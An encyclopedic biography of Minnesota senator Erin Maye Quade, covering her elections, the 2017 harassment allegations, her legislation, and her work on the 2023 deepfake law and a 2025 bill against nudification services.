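# Erin Maye Quade: Legislative Career and Work on AI Deepfake Abuse

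## From community organizer to the Minnesota House and the 2018 race for lieutenant governor

Erin Maye Quade is a Minnesota state senator from the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), the state's affiliate of the national Democratic Party. She represents Apple Valley, the Minneapolis suburb where she grew up, and some neighboring communities. She served one term in the state House of Representatives, from 2017 to 2019, ran for lieutenant governor in 2018, and has sat in the Senate since 2023. There she led two bills on AI-generated fakes, which became a 2023 law against deepfakes and a 2026 law against nudification services.

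A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with software so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Nudification uses such software to turn a picture of a clothed person, even an ordinary snapshot, into a realistic fake nude or sexual image.

### How bills and candidates advance in Minnesota

The Minnesota House has 134 members, who serve two-year terms, and the Senate has 67, whose terms normally run four years. Each bill has a chief author who leads it in one chamber, and other members can easily sign on as authors to show support. In less than three weeks in March 2017, four House members, including Maye Quade, signed on to a bill to fund food shelves (the local term for food pantries), according to the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *HF 1861*.

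"HF" stands for House File and "SF" for Senate File. Both chambers must pass a bill, so its backers usually introduce matching versions, called companion bills, in each chamber, and one of them becomes the law. The two chief authors can come from different parties. For example, a DFL representative led a school-meals bill, HF1985, and a Republican senator led its companion, SF1902, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Committee hears proposal that aims to reduce childhood hunger*.

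Before the general election, a party convention votes on whom to endorse, and voters then pick the nominee in an August primary. A candidate who lost at the convention can still run in the primary and win. Maye Quade's ticket had the endorsement in 2018 but lost the primary. She won her Senate primary in 2022 without being endorsed.

### From organizing to the 2016 election

Maye Quade graduated from the University of St. Thomas in 2008 with a degree in political science and justice and peace studies. As a student, she registered voters door to door with the College Democrats and met Erin Murphy, the DFL state representative whose district included the university. Murphy became her mentor and later her running mate. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder reported that most of Maye Quade's early work was community organizing. By 2015 she was on the staff of Keith Ellison, then a U.S. representative.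 Ellison later became state attorney general and, in that role, the defendant in a lawsuit over the 2026 law.

Ellison gave Maye Quade the idea of running for office. According to *Breaking the Ice* (Nelson, 2017), she was venting to him about childhood hunger in Apple Valley when he asked whether she was going to run. The question surprised her, she told the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder, because she thought of herself as someone who worked for candidates. He asked what she was waiting for, and she had no good answer.

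She described the hunger problem in slightly different ways. During the campaign she spoke of a 380 percent rise in poverty at her old elementary school, according to TommieMedia's *Tommie alumna Erin Maye Quade elected as state representative*. In 2018 she told reporters that child hunger in her community had risen 384 percent in the decade after she finished high school, the Minnesota House of Representatives reported. The numbers are so close that they may come from the same statistic, though one describes poverty at a school and the other hunger across a community.

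District 57A was an open seat because the Republican incumbent, Tara Mack, was not running again. Maye Quade kept her full-time job with Ellison and knocked on doors every day. In November 2016 she won with 11,825 votes, or 52.23%, according to the Minnesota Historical Election Archive's *Erin Maye Quade*. Her Republican opponent, Ali Jimenez-Hopper, received 10,758.

Future Caucus, in *Senator Erin Maye Quade (D-MN)*, describes her as the only Democrat to flip a state House seat in 2016, while other accounts list two. Election records support two. The Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *What percent of Minnesota legislators who run for re-election win?* (2016) lists every newcomer and departing member. Eleven of the newcomers were DFLers, and nine of them replaced other DFLers. The other two, Maye Quade and Andrew Carlson, replaced Republicans. Carlson unseated Chad Anderson by 12,084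 votes to 10,429, according to the Minnesota Historical Election Archive's *State House, District 50B, 2016 Election*.

However, Anderson had held 50B for only nine months. He won it by 130 votes in a February special election after the DFL incumbent resigned, according to returns in the Minnesota Historical Election Archive. Two seats therefore passed from Republicans to the DFL on election day. Hers can be called the only one solely by comparison with the 2014 general election, when Republicans won her seat but not 50B.

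Maye Quade was the third Black woman to win a seat in the House. She told Sahan Journal (2022) that she was also the first from outside Minneapolis and St. Paul to reach the Legislature.

### A first-term member in the minority

The same election left Republicans with a 76–57 House majority, up three seats, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Republicans solidify control of Minnesota House* (2016). Speaker Kurt Daudt, a Republican, put Maye Quade on three committees: Education Innovation Policy, Job Growth and Energy Affordability Policy and Finance, and the Veterans Affairs Division. She told Nelson that in her first session she was surprised by how casually some bills advanced with a flaw that the author promised to fix later. She often felt she was the only one who could see the flaw.

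Maye Quade had campaigned on child hunger, and on her first day in office she raised the issue with Rod Hamilton, a Republican from Mountain Lake. That led to the Child Hunger Caucus, which she launched in early March 2018 with Hamilton and another Republican, Tony Jurgens of Cottage Grove. They planned to combine help from businesses and nonprofits with possible new legislation. A House resolution on child hunger followed on March 12, with all three among its sponsors. It died in the Rules and Legislative Administration Committee, according to the *Comments* page on LegiScan, a bill-tracking service.

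Maye Quade told Sahan Journal that she "still got a bill passed" as a freshman in the minority, and her Future Caucus profile credits her with passing "bills through a Republican controlled House". Neither source names a bill, so it is hard to confirm that she passed one of her own. She may well have, since a minority member can pass a minor or local bill with the majority's consent, but the claim rests on her own account and the profile.

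### The 2017 harassment allegations

In November 2017, as allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein prompted women in many fields to speak out, Maye Quade accused two fellow legislators, a DFLer and a Republican, of sexual harassment.

Her complaint against Dan Schoen, a DFL state senator, concerned his conduct in December 2015, when he was in the House and she had just become a candidate. Protesters were then occupying the streets around a Minneapolis police station after an officer killed Jamar Clark. She told MinnPost, in *Multiple women accuse Minnesota state Senator Dan Schoen of sexual harassment* (2017), that Schoen, whom she had never met, texted her advice about what to post on the subject and asked several times to meet for a drink. She declined. That evening he suggested that she come over and mentioned that his children were not home. He then sent a text that she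 took to be meant for someone else: "I almost got her. Working on her pretty hard, but I almost got her." She took a screenshot and showed it to Murphy, then the deputy minority leader. "How do you report a feeling?" she said, explaining why she chose not to go further.

Other women accused Schoen, including Lindsey Port, a former House candidate, who said he had grabbed her buttocks at a party event. Schoen called the allegations "either completely false" or "taken far out of context", and apologized to anyone he had made uncomfortable. His lawyer, Paul Rogosheske, said Maye Quade had misread texts in which Schoen was trying to change her rhetoric about the Clark shooting, according to MPR News' *Schoen lawyer suggests mistakes, politics drove sex misconduct claims* (2017). Leaders of his own party had called on him to resign, and he faced a Senate ethics investigation if he stayed. He announced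 that he would resign on December 15, and Rogosheske said Schoen could no longer serve his district effectively.

Hardly anyone disputed what Tony Cornish, the Republican chair of the House public safety committee, had written to Maye Quade. She gave reporters texts in which he joked about getting caught staring at her on the House floor and blamed her for it: "Look too damn good." Cornish called this "a poor attempt at humor with a colleague" and apologized, MPR News reported in *Lawmaker, lobbyist say Rep. Cornish sexually harassed them* (2017).

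Sarah Walker, a lobbyist, made the more serious accusations against Cornish. She said he had repeatedly propositioned her and had made a sexual remark in his office. He called her account of the office encounter "damned lies" and said their texts were between consenting adults. Twelve days later he signed a settlement with her that required him to resign, pay her $4,200 in legal fees and apologize publicly, according to MPR News' *Rep. Cornish to resign amid sexual misconduct accusations* (2017). In his statement he apologized for "unwelcome behavior" toward Walker and others.

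Maye Quade said she had complained to DFL leaders about Cornish during the 2017 session. Daudt said that the DFL minority leader, Melissa Hortman, had brought him only general concerns, without names. In a statement, Maye Quade called that false and said someone had told him specifically.

After the swift resignations, the rules changed slowly. Maye Quade, Port and Representative Jamie Becker-Finn proposed a task force that would include people from outside the Legislature, so that legislators would not write the remedies alone, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *Sexual Harassment at the Capitol*. A $30,000 inquiry for the House found that people doubted members would face discipline, and that this doubt might discourage complaints. Yet MPR News reported in *Minnesota House sexual harassment policy faces first test* (2018) that the 2018 session produced only a new House policy, while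 several major harassment bills failed. Hortman said lawmakers had done "pretty close to nothing".

### The 24-hour sit-in

Gun legislation stalled in the same session. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, students and activists in Minnesota pressed for background checks on gun sales and transfers and a requirement to report lost or stolen firearms. A House committee tabled both measures, and Senate committees did not hear them.

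On April 24 Maye Quade began a 24-hour sit-in at the center of the House floor, bringing food, a blanket and photographs of people who had died in shootings. One showed Chase Passauer, a 23-year-old law clerk and former colleague of her wife. "There's not a lot I can do, but I can do this," she told MinnPost (*Rep. Erin Maye Quade starts 24-hour sit-in on Minnesota House floor*, 2018). She was in the minority and had no seat on the public safety committee. Several DFL members joined her for part of the time, as did one Republican, Dario Anselmo of Edina. She pointed to a Star Tribune poll in which 90 percent of respondents favored background checks on all gun sales. The same poll found 86 percent support for mandatory reporting (Golden, *DFL Rep. Erin Maye Quade ends House floor sit-in*, 2018).

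The protest drew heavy news coverage and a gallery full of supporters. On the day it ended, Daudt disclosed that compromise talks had been going on behind the scenes for some time and said he thought a bill could still pass, MPR News reported in *Daudt* (2018). The talks predated the sit-in, so the protest could at most have prompted Daudt to disclose them. No law followed. In May 2026, when DFL members planned another overnight sit-in over guns, the House's news service concluded in *House DFLers ramp up push for vote on gun control package* that Maye Quade's sit-in had not changed the Legislature's direction in 2018.

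### The 2018 ticket and the years out of office

Murphy, by then running for governor, chose Maye Quade as her running mate in June 2018. The DFL convention endorsed them, making Maye Quade, at 32, the first LGBTQ person on a ticket endorsed by a major Minnesota party. They were also the DFL's first all-woman ticket for governor. Salon's *Don’t talk about race, guns or being gay, they said* (2018) presented her as having won a suburban seat by rejecting the "mythological middle".

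The endorsement did not clear the field. U.S. Representative Tim Walz and his running mate, state Representative Peggy Flanagan, stayed in the race. Lori Swanson, the three-term attorney general, entered it after a little-known challenger embarrassed her at the party convention, and ran with U.S. Representative Rick Nolan. On August 14 the primary came out like this:

| Ticket | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
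| Walz and Flanagan | 242,832 | 41.60% |
| Murphy and Maye Quade | 186,969 | 32.03% |
| Swanson and Nolan | 143,517 | 24.59% |

Two minor tickets shared the rest. The vote totals give little reason to blame Murphy's loss on the three-way split. If Swanson had not run and all her voters had voted for Walz or Murphy instead, Murphy would have needed about seven in ten of them to overtake Walz. Nothing in the returns suggests that they favored Murphy so heavily.

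A more likely explanation is that the two electorates differed. Murphy had won over the convention delegates, who are committed party activists, but about 584,000 people voted in the primary ten weeks later. Walz had won elections across a congressional district and Swanson across the whole state, while Murphy and Maye Quade had each represented a single state House district. Of the three main tickets, the endorsed pair was therefore probably the least familiar to ordinary voters, though vote totals alone cannot prove that familiarity decided the race.

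Maye Quade had not sought re-election to the House, so her term ended in January 2019 and she took a break from electoral politics. She announced a run for the state Senate in October 2021. By 2022 she was advocacy director at Gender Justice, an organization that works for gender equity through the law, where she handled public education, partnerships and coalition-building. In Jejune Magazine's *Our Favorite Progressive Candidates in 2022*, she traced her decision to run for the Senate to the conversation with Ellison six years earlier. She now remembered his question as "What are you going to do to change the system?"

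## The Minnesota Senate: elections, committees and main legislation

Greg Clausen, a fellow DFLer, was Apple Valley's senator when Maye Quade announced her Senate campaign, but he did not seek re-election in 2022. Redistricting also placed the city in District 56, along with parts of Rosemount and Eagan, so no incumbent was running there. Maye Quade and Justin Emmerich competed for the DFL endorsement.

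### The convention and the 2022 election

The convention met on a Saturday in April 2022. Maye Quade had gone into labor early that morning, but she gave her speech and took questions, with a contraction during each. Emmerich led the first ballot 91–74, according to My9NJ's *Minnesota state senate candidate gives speech while in labor, pausing for contractions*, but the contest went to another round. Upworthy reported that to continue, Maye Quade would have had to stay and persuade delegates to switch. She withdrew around midday and left for the hospital. Emmerich then won the final round unopposed, and Maye Quade gave birth at 2:20 the next morning.

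Some party activists blamed Emmerich for not asking the convention to stop. He replied that he would have agreed to suspend or postpone it if anyone had formally asked. But Emma McBride, who attended as a Maye Quade supporter and worked for the group Women Winning, said in *A candidate gave a speech while in labor* that Maye Quade had asked Emmerich personally and he had not agreed. A formal request would have needed the support of two-thirds of the delegates, which the campaign thought was out of reach. The first ballot suggests why, since two-thirds of its 165 votes is 110, and Maye Quade would have needed all of her own delegates and 36 of Emmerich's.

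McBride also faulted party leaders for not stepping in when they could see that a candidate was in active labor. EMILYs List, a national group that backs women in politics, endorsed Maye Quade when she continued her campaign and spoke of removing obstacles that keep mothers from running. Holding several rounds of voting in person favors candidates who can stay all day. Under a two-thirds rule, any exception depends largely on the opponent's supporters.

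Eischens (2022) reported in *Candidate who delivered speech while in labor may run in primary election* that Maye Quade had agreed during the convention to abide by the endorsement. In May she decided to run in the primary anyway. She won it on August 9 with 4,101 votes, or 64.61%, to Emmerich's 2,246, according to the Minnesota Historical Election Archive's *State Senate, District 56, 2022 Election*. This was the reverse of 2018, when she had won over the delegates but lost with the voters. She had represented much of the area in the House, and the speech had brought her national attention. Either could have helped her, but the returns don't separate their effects.

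Maye Quade told Sahan Journal (2022) that abortion rights became the issue voters raised most often at the door after the U.S. Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June. Her priorities also included single-payer health care and job creation. In a candidate survey for Ballotpedia's *Erin Maye Quade*, she said that in the House she had passed wider tax benefits for the spouses of disabled veterans and a program for first-time homebuyers. On November 8 she defeated the Republican, Jim Bean, with 22,281 votes (56.66%) to his 17,007.

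Five Black women ran for the Senate that year, and three won: Maye Quade, Clare Oumou Verbeten and Zaynab Mohamed. They became the first Black women to serve there in the state's 164 years. Maye Quade and Oumou Verbeten were also the Senate's first openly LGBTQ women, according to the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Erin K. Maye Quade*. Maye Quade described herself as the first out lesbian elected to the Senate and its first Black mother.

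### Committees and a majority of one

The library lists these committees for her:

| Legislature | Committees |
|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Education Finance; Education Policy; Human Services; State and Local Government and Veterans |
| 2025–2026 | Education Finance; Education Policy; Human Services; State and Local Government |

Its record doesn't list her as chair or vice chair of any of these committees. She became vice chair of the People of Color and Indigenous caucus, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder.

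A bill needs 34 votes to pass the 67-member Senate, and the DFL held exactly 34 seats. Without Republican support for a DFL bill, any one DFL senator could therefore block it or demand changes. In 2023 and 2024 the party also held the House and the governor's office, so it could enact laws without Republican votes if its caucus stayed united. Murphy, Maye Quade's mentor and former running mate, became majority leader in February 2024 and took over the job of keeping the caucus united, MPR News' *Politics Friday* (2024) reported.

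By January 2025, the DFL had lost its House majority, and the death of Senator Kari Dziedzic had left the Senate tied until a special election. That month the two Senate caucuses agreed to share power. Committees got co-chairs from both parties, and a bill needed a majority of all of a committee's members, not just of those voting, according to the journal of the Minnesota Senate (2025). On an evenly divided committee, a bill therefore needed at least one vote from the other party. The DFL later regained its 34–33 majority and held it through two more special elections that November, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *November Elections Keep DFL Control in Senate, Create Two New House Vacancies* (2025). But party-line bills still could not pass the House, and Maye Quade's most prominent technology bills in these two years had Republican partners.

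### Reproductive health, schools and child protection

The Protect Reproductive Options (PRO) Act of 2023, HF 1, wrote into state law a right to make one's own decisions about abortion, contraception and fertility care. Maye Quade was a co-author, not the chief author. The Senate, where the majority party held a one-seat advantage, passed the bill 34–33, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in late January. Republicans objected mainly that it set no limit on abortion late in pregnancy.

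Maye Quade was chief author of a related bill, SF 70. Minnesota courts had found several abortion restrictions unconstitutional, in cases including *Doe v. Gomez*, but they remained in statute. SF 70 would have amended or repealed them, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Apple Valley's Senator Erin Maye Quade* (2023). Legislators repealed many of the restrictions in May 2023 as part of a larger health bill. She also co-authored SF 165, to protect patients and providers from prosecution by other states, as she had promised in her campaign. Its House companion became law in April 2023.

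Legislation on insurance coverage for fertility treatment has moved more slowly. SF 1961, from 2025, would have required private health plans to cover infertility treatment and standard fertility preservation, and extended the coverage to the state's public programs, MinnesotaCare and medical assistance. A later bill in the same two-year Legislature, SF 3615, proposed the health plan requirement again, which suggests that the first bill had stalled. The bill-tracking site track.mn lists both bills for her.

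Childhood hunger first brought Maye Quade into politics. She told the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder that one of her bills provided $5 million in emergency funding for food shelves. She also sees universal school meals as part of the solution.

Her main school measure is the READ Act, a 2023 law that requires schools to teach reading with research-backed methods. In a questionnaire from the state teachers' union, Education Minnesota's *DFL 2026 Minnesota Legislative Screening* (2026), she said she was the law's chief author and had made sure its curriculum reflected the state's diversity. She also objected that the state's formula for literacy aid rewards schools whose students already read well. She proposed basing part of the aid on poverty and the number of English learners, and giving the rest to schools with struggling readers. She thinks the state could drop its third-grade reading test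 once the READ Act is fully in place.

Maye Quade was the primary sponsor of two child welfare bills in 2025. SF 1786 would have changed licensing, training and background-check rules for people who foster a relative's child, and SF 1682 would have changed the definition of neglect. Each received a second committee referral that March, according to LegiPlex's *Erin Maye Quade Authored & Sponsored Legislation*.

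A bill on grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to sexually abuse them, had much broader support. SF 3969 and its companion, HF 3489, proposed to make grooming a crime and add reporting duties for licensing boards. The House passed the legislation 133–0 on April 27, 2026. Maye Quade, the Senate sponsor, told colleagues on the floor that she was nine when a grown man first made a sexual remark about her body, MPR News (2026) reported. She said that when she was 14, her best friend was in a years-long relationship with a 24-year-old man.

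### Technology bills

Maye Quade led the 2023 law against deepfakes, which Eric Lucero, a Republican from St. Michael who works in cybersecurity, co-authored. In June 2025 she was working on bills to study AI's environmental effects and to ban AI from utilization review, the process in which a health insurer decides whether care is necessary (MPR News, 2025). She told the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder that legislators had never applied existing rules, such as those on price fixing, to the digital world.

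She and Lucero took a package of bills to the Senate's judiciary and public safety committee on March 9, 2026. The package covered AI in health insurance decisions, children's use of chatbots and prices that software changes in real time, according to MPR News' *Slate of bills looking to regulate AI introduced at Minnesota Capitol* (2026). Another bill, SF 1886, would require companies to tell people when they are communicating with AI. At a news conference that morning, she called the rollout of consumer AI "a five-alarm fire for our society", according to FOX 9's *MN lawmakers introduce AI regulations aimed at protecting children, curtailing surveillance*.

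As an example of the pricing problem, Maye Quade had said a year earlier that a store with digital price labels could charge $1.50 more for ice cream on a hot day.

The chatbot bill was the most far-reaching of the package. In *S.F. No. 1857*, Maye Quade, Lucero and colleagues (2025) proposed to bar companies from making chatbots available to anyone under 18. The bill included a private right of action, which would let an injured person sue without waiting for the state to act and seek damages, statutory damages of up to $1,000 and a court order. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million. Companies already serving minors would have to wind down the service without harming those minors before the ban began on January 15, 2027.

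The ban's scope would depend on how the bill defines a chatbot. Minnesota Reformer's *Minnesota lawmakers seek to regulate artificial intelligence* described the bill as covering chatbots like ChatGPT. As amended by April, however, the bill defined a chatbot as a conversational system whose behavior would lead a reasonable person to believe it was conveying humanity, sentience, emotions or desires, and it excluded voice-activated assistants on devices such as smart speakers. A company could argue that a plain-spoken homework helper falls outside that definition, and a court would have to decide how humanlike a product's behavior must be for the ban to apply.

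Maye Quade argued for the bill by saying that children were already being harmed. She spoke of children as young as nine "dying by suicide, developing eating disorders, engaging in self-harm", according to FOX 9's *Minnesota AI restrictions*. She also argued that a chatbot could raise almost any subject with a child, including disturbing ones. She had been talking with AI companies and thought a compromise was possible, but said she could accept their opposition. The bill cleared two committees on which she did not sit, judiciary in March and commerce on April 7. FastDemocracy's *SF 1857* lists no floor vote.

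Police objected to a different bill in the package, SF 1120, which would have stopped government agencies from requesting the kind of location data obtained with so-called reverse warrants. These warrants let investigators who have no suspect make a technology company identify every phone that was near a crime scene, or everyone who searched for a certain phrase. Civil liberties advocates say this amounts to searching a crowd and violates the Fourth Amendment. Drew Evans, who leads the state Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, testified in writing that the ban would take away a "critical investigative tool" and make crimes harder to solve.

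Maye Quade also sponsored SF 4114, a proposed amendment to the state constitution declaring that AI has no right to free speech. She defended it against critics in an editorial, according to the National Constitution Center's *Minnesota considers banning free speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*. A free speech group warned that the AI proposals could have unintended consequences for Minnesotans' constitutional rights, The Center Square reported. The amendment is hard to limit to machines because people use AI to write and publish, so a court would have to separate the software's speech from the user's.

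In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order giving the attorney general power to sue states over their AI laws. Maye Quade said states should not back down. She said technology companies claimed they could cure cancer "but not comply with 50 different laws in states".

Maye Quade and Michael Kreun, a Republican, led a bill in the Senate on social media accounts for children under 16. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, so it got further than the chatbot ban. According to CBS News, the bill would require verified parental consent to open an account and ban endless scrolling, automatic video and paid advertising on those accounts. Platforms could use the data they collected from these children only to verify age. The two senators said parents were desperate for such a law. Unlike the chatbot bill, it lets children keep using the product under new conditions,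 which may help explain its wider support.

Maye Quade has also tried to tax technology companies. In the Education Minnesota questionnaire, she listed SF 3425, a tax on social media companies, and SF 5231, which would end a tax exemption for data centers and reverse a $250 million cut to special education. She also described a visit to her old school, Eastview High School, where students stood up and cheered when an administrator spoke in favor of returning to paper, pencil and books. She had been working on a bill about classroom technology and had expected less support from students.

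### Re-election in 2026

No DFLer challenged Maye Quade for the nomination in 2026. On November 3 she won a second term with 28,435 votes, or 62.93%, to 16,709 for the Republican, Raymond David Petersen. Her share rose by about six points from 2022. The DFL's share of the statewide Senate vote rose by about five points, so most of her gain probably reflects a good year for the party.

The DFL won at least 39 Senate seats, enough to pass a bill without five of its own senators. It also took back the House and kept the governor's office, according to CBS News' *Dems flips Minnesota House, ending divided government and delivering DFL trifecta 2.0* (2026). Senators again chose Bobby Joe Champion as their president (Jasmine McBride, *Bobby Joe Champion Returns as Minnesota Senate President*, 2026). Kreun lost his seat, but Lucero won re-election.

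Bills that did not pass in 2025 or 2026 must start over when the new Legislature meets on January 12, 2027. A new House committee will handle emerging technology, including AI and social media, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Session Daily* (2026).

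## The 2023 deepfake law and the case that showed its limits

Maye Quade took up deepfakes in her first months in the Senate. She said watching AI advance "even in the last year" had worried her and that Minnesota had nothing in place, Ahmed reported in *Minnesota lawmakers pass bill to criminalize people who share political and sexual* (2023). A few other states, including Texas, California and Virginia, had already passed similar laws.

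By mid-March 2023, her bill, SF 1394, combined a right to sue over sexual deepfakes with a new crime of using deepfakes to influence an election (Stangl, 2023, *S.F. No. 1394*). Zack Stephenson, a DFLer from Coon Rapids, was chief author of the House companion, HF 1370, the version that became law as chapter 58 of that year's session laws.

### How the bill passed

The House passed HF 1370 127–0 on March 30, and the Senate then took it up in place of Maye Quade's bill. *Bill regulating 'deepfake' technology passes Minnesota Senate* (Faircloth, 2023) reports that Maye Quade gave a speech on the Senate floor warning that deepfakes could ruin lives and threaten democracy, and revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The Senate passed the bill 64–1 on May 10. The only opponent, Republican Nathan Wesenberg of Little Falls, said he wanted a higher civil penalty.

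Lucero, the bill's Republican co-author, argued on the floor that the state needed to get something into law because the technology would keep advancing. He also served with Maye Quade on the conference committee, the group of legislators from both chambers that settles differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill.

The House version exempted sexual deepfakes that were parody, satire, commentary or criticism, or that had political or news value. The Senate voted unanimously to remove the exemption, according to GovTech's *Minnesota May Ban Using AI to Make Explicit Images of Real People*.

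The committee's first compromise passed the House 71–57 on May 12. LegiScan's *MN HF1370* shows that the House reversed itself three days later and sent the bill back to the committee. A second compromise passed the House 131–0 and the Senate 66–1. Governor Walz signed the bill on May 26, and it took effect on August 1, 2023.

### What the law covers

The act lets people sue anyone who disseminates a sexual deepfake of them knowing that they did not consent to its public release. The deepfake must look realistic, and the person must be identifiable, either from the image or from details displayed with it, such as a name or phone number. It can show either the person in a sexual act or intimate parts, generated by software or belonging to someone else, presented as the person's own. The act therefore covers both nudified photographs and videos that put one person's face on another's body.

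The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370* allows a successful plaintiff to recover financial losses, damages for mental anguish, any profit the defendant made, attorney fees and a civil penalty of up to $100,000. *Act Summary Chapter 58*, from the House research office (Johnson and Davis, 2023), mistakenly gives the penalty as $10,000. A court can also order the defendant to stop, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for disobeying. The deadline for suing does not start until the victim discovers the dissemination.

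Intentional dissemination is also a crime if the offender knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted did not consent to it. The basic offense is a gross misdemeanor. The maximum rises to three years in prison and a $5,000 fine if, for example, the offender posted the image on a website, wanted to profit from it or meant to harass the victim. A person who agreed to the making of a deepfake can still object to its release. The law's exemptions include criminal investigations, medical treatment, research and matters of public interest.

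The act applies only to disseminating deepfakes. For the crime, dissemination means publishing the image or giving it to at least one person other than the one depicted. The act does not prohibit making or keeping a sexual deepfake, although the Minnesota House titled its official notice *New law criminalizes creating sex-related deep fake activity*.

The election section makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake of someone without their consent in the 90 days before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024 legislators extended the restricted periods and required state and local candidates who violate the section to forfeit their nomination or office. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal appeals court upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary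 Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the court found that a parodist who labels his videos had no standing to sue, because labeled parodies are not deepfakes under the law, and that the other plaintiff, a legislator who had voted for the law, had waited too long. The court did not decide whether the law violates free speech, and the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing in March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison*. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, has sued separately. In September 2026 Ellison asked a judge to dismiss its amended challenge, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

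### Molly Kelley's case

In June 2024 Molly Kelley, a law student from Otsego, learned that a man she considered a close family friend had used photographs from her social media to make sexual images and videos of her. His estranged wife had found the files on his computer and photographed the screen, according to a 2025 CNBC investigation republished by Newsio. Kelley said he had also targeted "about 80, 85 other women", most of them in Minnesota and some people she knew, according to Insurance Journal's *Minnesota Bill Aims to Combat Sexually Explicit, AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2025). She told the friends she recognized, and bought facial-recognition software to help identify the rest.

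The man had used DeepSwap to merge the women's faces with other women's nude bodies. The website requires no technical skill and charges $19.99 a month for premium features. He admitted making the deepfakes and told CNBC that he felt guilty and ashamed.

Kelley told the Star Tribune that she stopped going to work in person because she feared clients and coworkers had seen the videos (*Minnesota Senate bill targets websites where users create ‘deepfake’ porn videos*, 2025). Megan Hurley, a massage therapist whose photos the man had also used, missed two months of work. Another of the women, Jessica Guistolise, told a House committee that she had been afraid to leave her house for weeks, according to the Minnesota House's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*.

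As far as the women knew, the images existed only on the man's computer, though some news reports described them as circulating online and Hurley said they would be on the internet forever. The women worried that copies remained on a server, although DeepSwap states in its privacy policy that it deletes content after seven days. Kelley searched pornography sites, and in April 2026 she was still waiting for the images to surface, according to Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. Hurley told CNBC that she had asked an ex-boyfriend and other male friends to take a screenshot if they came across her in AI-generated pornography, because it would prove dissemination.

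Several of the women went to the police. Kelley said officers told her to ask the man politely to stop.

### Why the existing laws did not apply

The images met most of the tests in the 2023 law, but not the one for dissemination. They were realistic and sexual, and they showed identifiable women who had not consented. Police told the women they would have to prove that someone had intentionally shared the images, according to FOX 9's *‘Nudified’ photos victimized Minnesota women who now hope for change*. Suing the man under the 2023 law would also have required proof of dissemination.

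Maye Quade told the Star Tribune that website operators disseminate the images, and so break the 2023 law, when they send the finished picture back to the user, but that nobody had prosecuted one for it. The law's wording partly supports her, because giving the image to even one person other than the person depicted is enough. However, a prosecutor would have to show that the operator knew or should have known that the woman did not consent. The act also protects online services from liability based solely on content that someone else provided. The user provides the photograph but the service produces the nude image, so a court could rule either way.

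Minnesota's older law on nonconsensual sexual images, often called its "revenge porn" law, closely resembles the 2023 act. It also deals with dissemination, so it did not apply to the man either. In addition, it covers private sexual images, and he had none of Kelley, only her face on another woman's body. Kelley gave reporters a slightly different explanation, saying there was no sign of ill intent and that the images had not been made consensually.

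Possessing a sexual image can be a crime in itself when the image shows a minor. All the women were adults, so a criminal case still required proof that someone had shared the files.

The federal Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, almost a year after Kelley learned of the images. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The crime requires publication, which was missing in Kelley's case. The act also doesn't let victims sue for damages, Route Fifty reported. Kelley had testified for it in 2024, according to *Minnesota legislature passes bill to ban nudification apps* by RAINN (the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network), the largest U.S. organization against sexual violence.

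### From the person who shares to the service that creates

Kelley began calling everyone she could think of. Looking for help, the women reached Maye Quade, who had sponsored the 2023 law, and Kelley arranged a video call with her in early August 2024. Several of the women told the senator what had happened and how little the law could do about it. They met again in late October.

Maye Quade later said she was "horrified" to learn that the 2023 law had not fully addressed the problem. She explained that legislators had wanted to have some law in place because the technology was advancing so quickly.

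Maye Quade tried to close the gap by targeting the services that generate such images rather than making it illegal for individuals to create or possess them. Kelley supported this approach, noting that the images would not exist without a third party and a machine learning model. Targeting services could also prevent far more abuse than prosecuting individual users. A July 2025 report co-authored by Alexios Mantzarlis, an AI security expert at Cornell Tech, found that 85 nudification services together drew 18.6 million unique visitors a month, according to CNBC.

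Maye Quade told reporters at a news conference on February 24, 2025, that "the harm is not in the dissemination, it's in the creation," GovTech reported. She has compared nudification to peeping through someone's window and taking explicit photographs, which is illegal even if the photographer never shows them to anyone. The comparison is imperfect because the software invents a body rather than photographing a real one.

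Kelley and Hurley's experience gives her argument some support. They lost time at work and no longer felt safe, even though there was no proof that the man had shown the images to anyone. But much of their distress came from the fear that others had seen the images or would see them, so it is hard to separate the harm of creating them from the threat of dissemination.

Sandi Johnson, RAINN's senior legislative policy counsel, made a more practical case for the bill. She said that once images spread, victims find it nearly impossible to get them removed, so the state has to stop services from making them. Even someone who thinks the serious harm begins with sharing could accept that argument.

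Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagreed with the new approach. He called deepfakes a very serious problem but said people have a right to create erotic imagery for their own use, and that legislators should focus on the harm caused by distribution.

### The first nudification bill, SF 1119

Maye Quade's new bill, SF 1119, went to its first Senate committee on February 6, 2025. Republicans Lucero and Zach Duckworth signed on, as did DFLers Omar Fateh and Melissa Wiklund.

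The bill defined "nudify" as altering an image or video to reveal an intimate part that the original did not show. According to *S.F. No. 1119* (Premo, 2025), anyone who controlled a website, app or other software would have to keep users from accessing, downloading or using it for that purpose. In practice, companies would have to turn the function off for people in Minnesota. Maye Quade said this was feasible and pointed out that Facebook's AI tool already refused to make explicit images.

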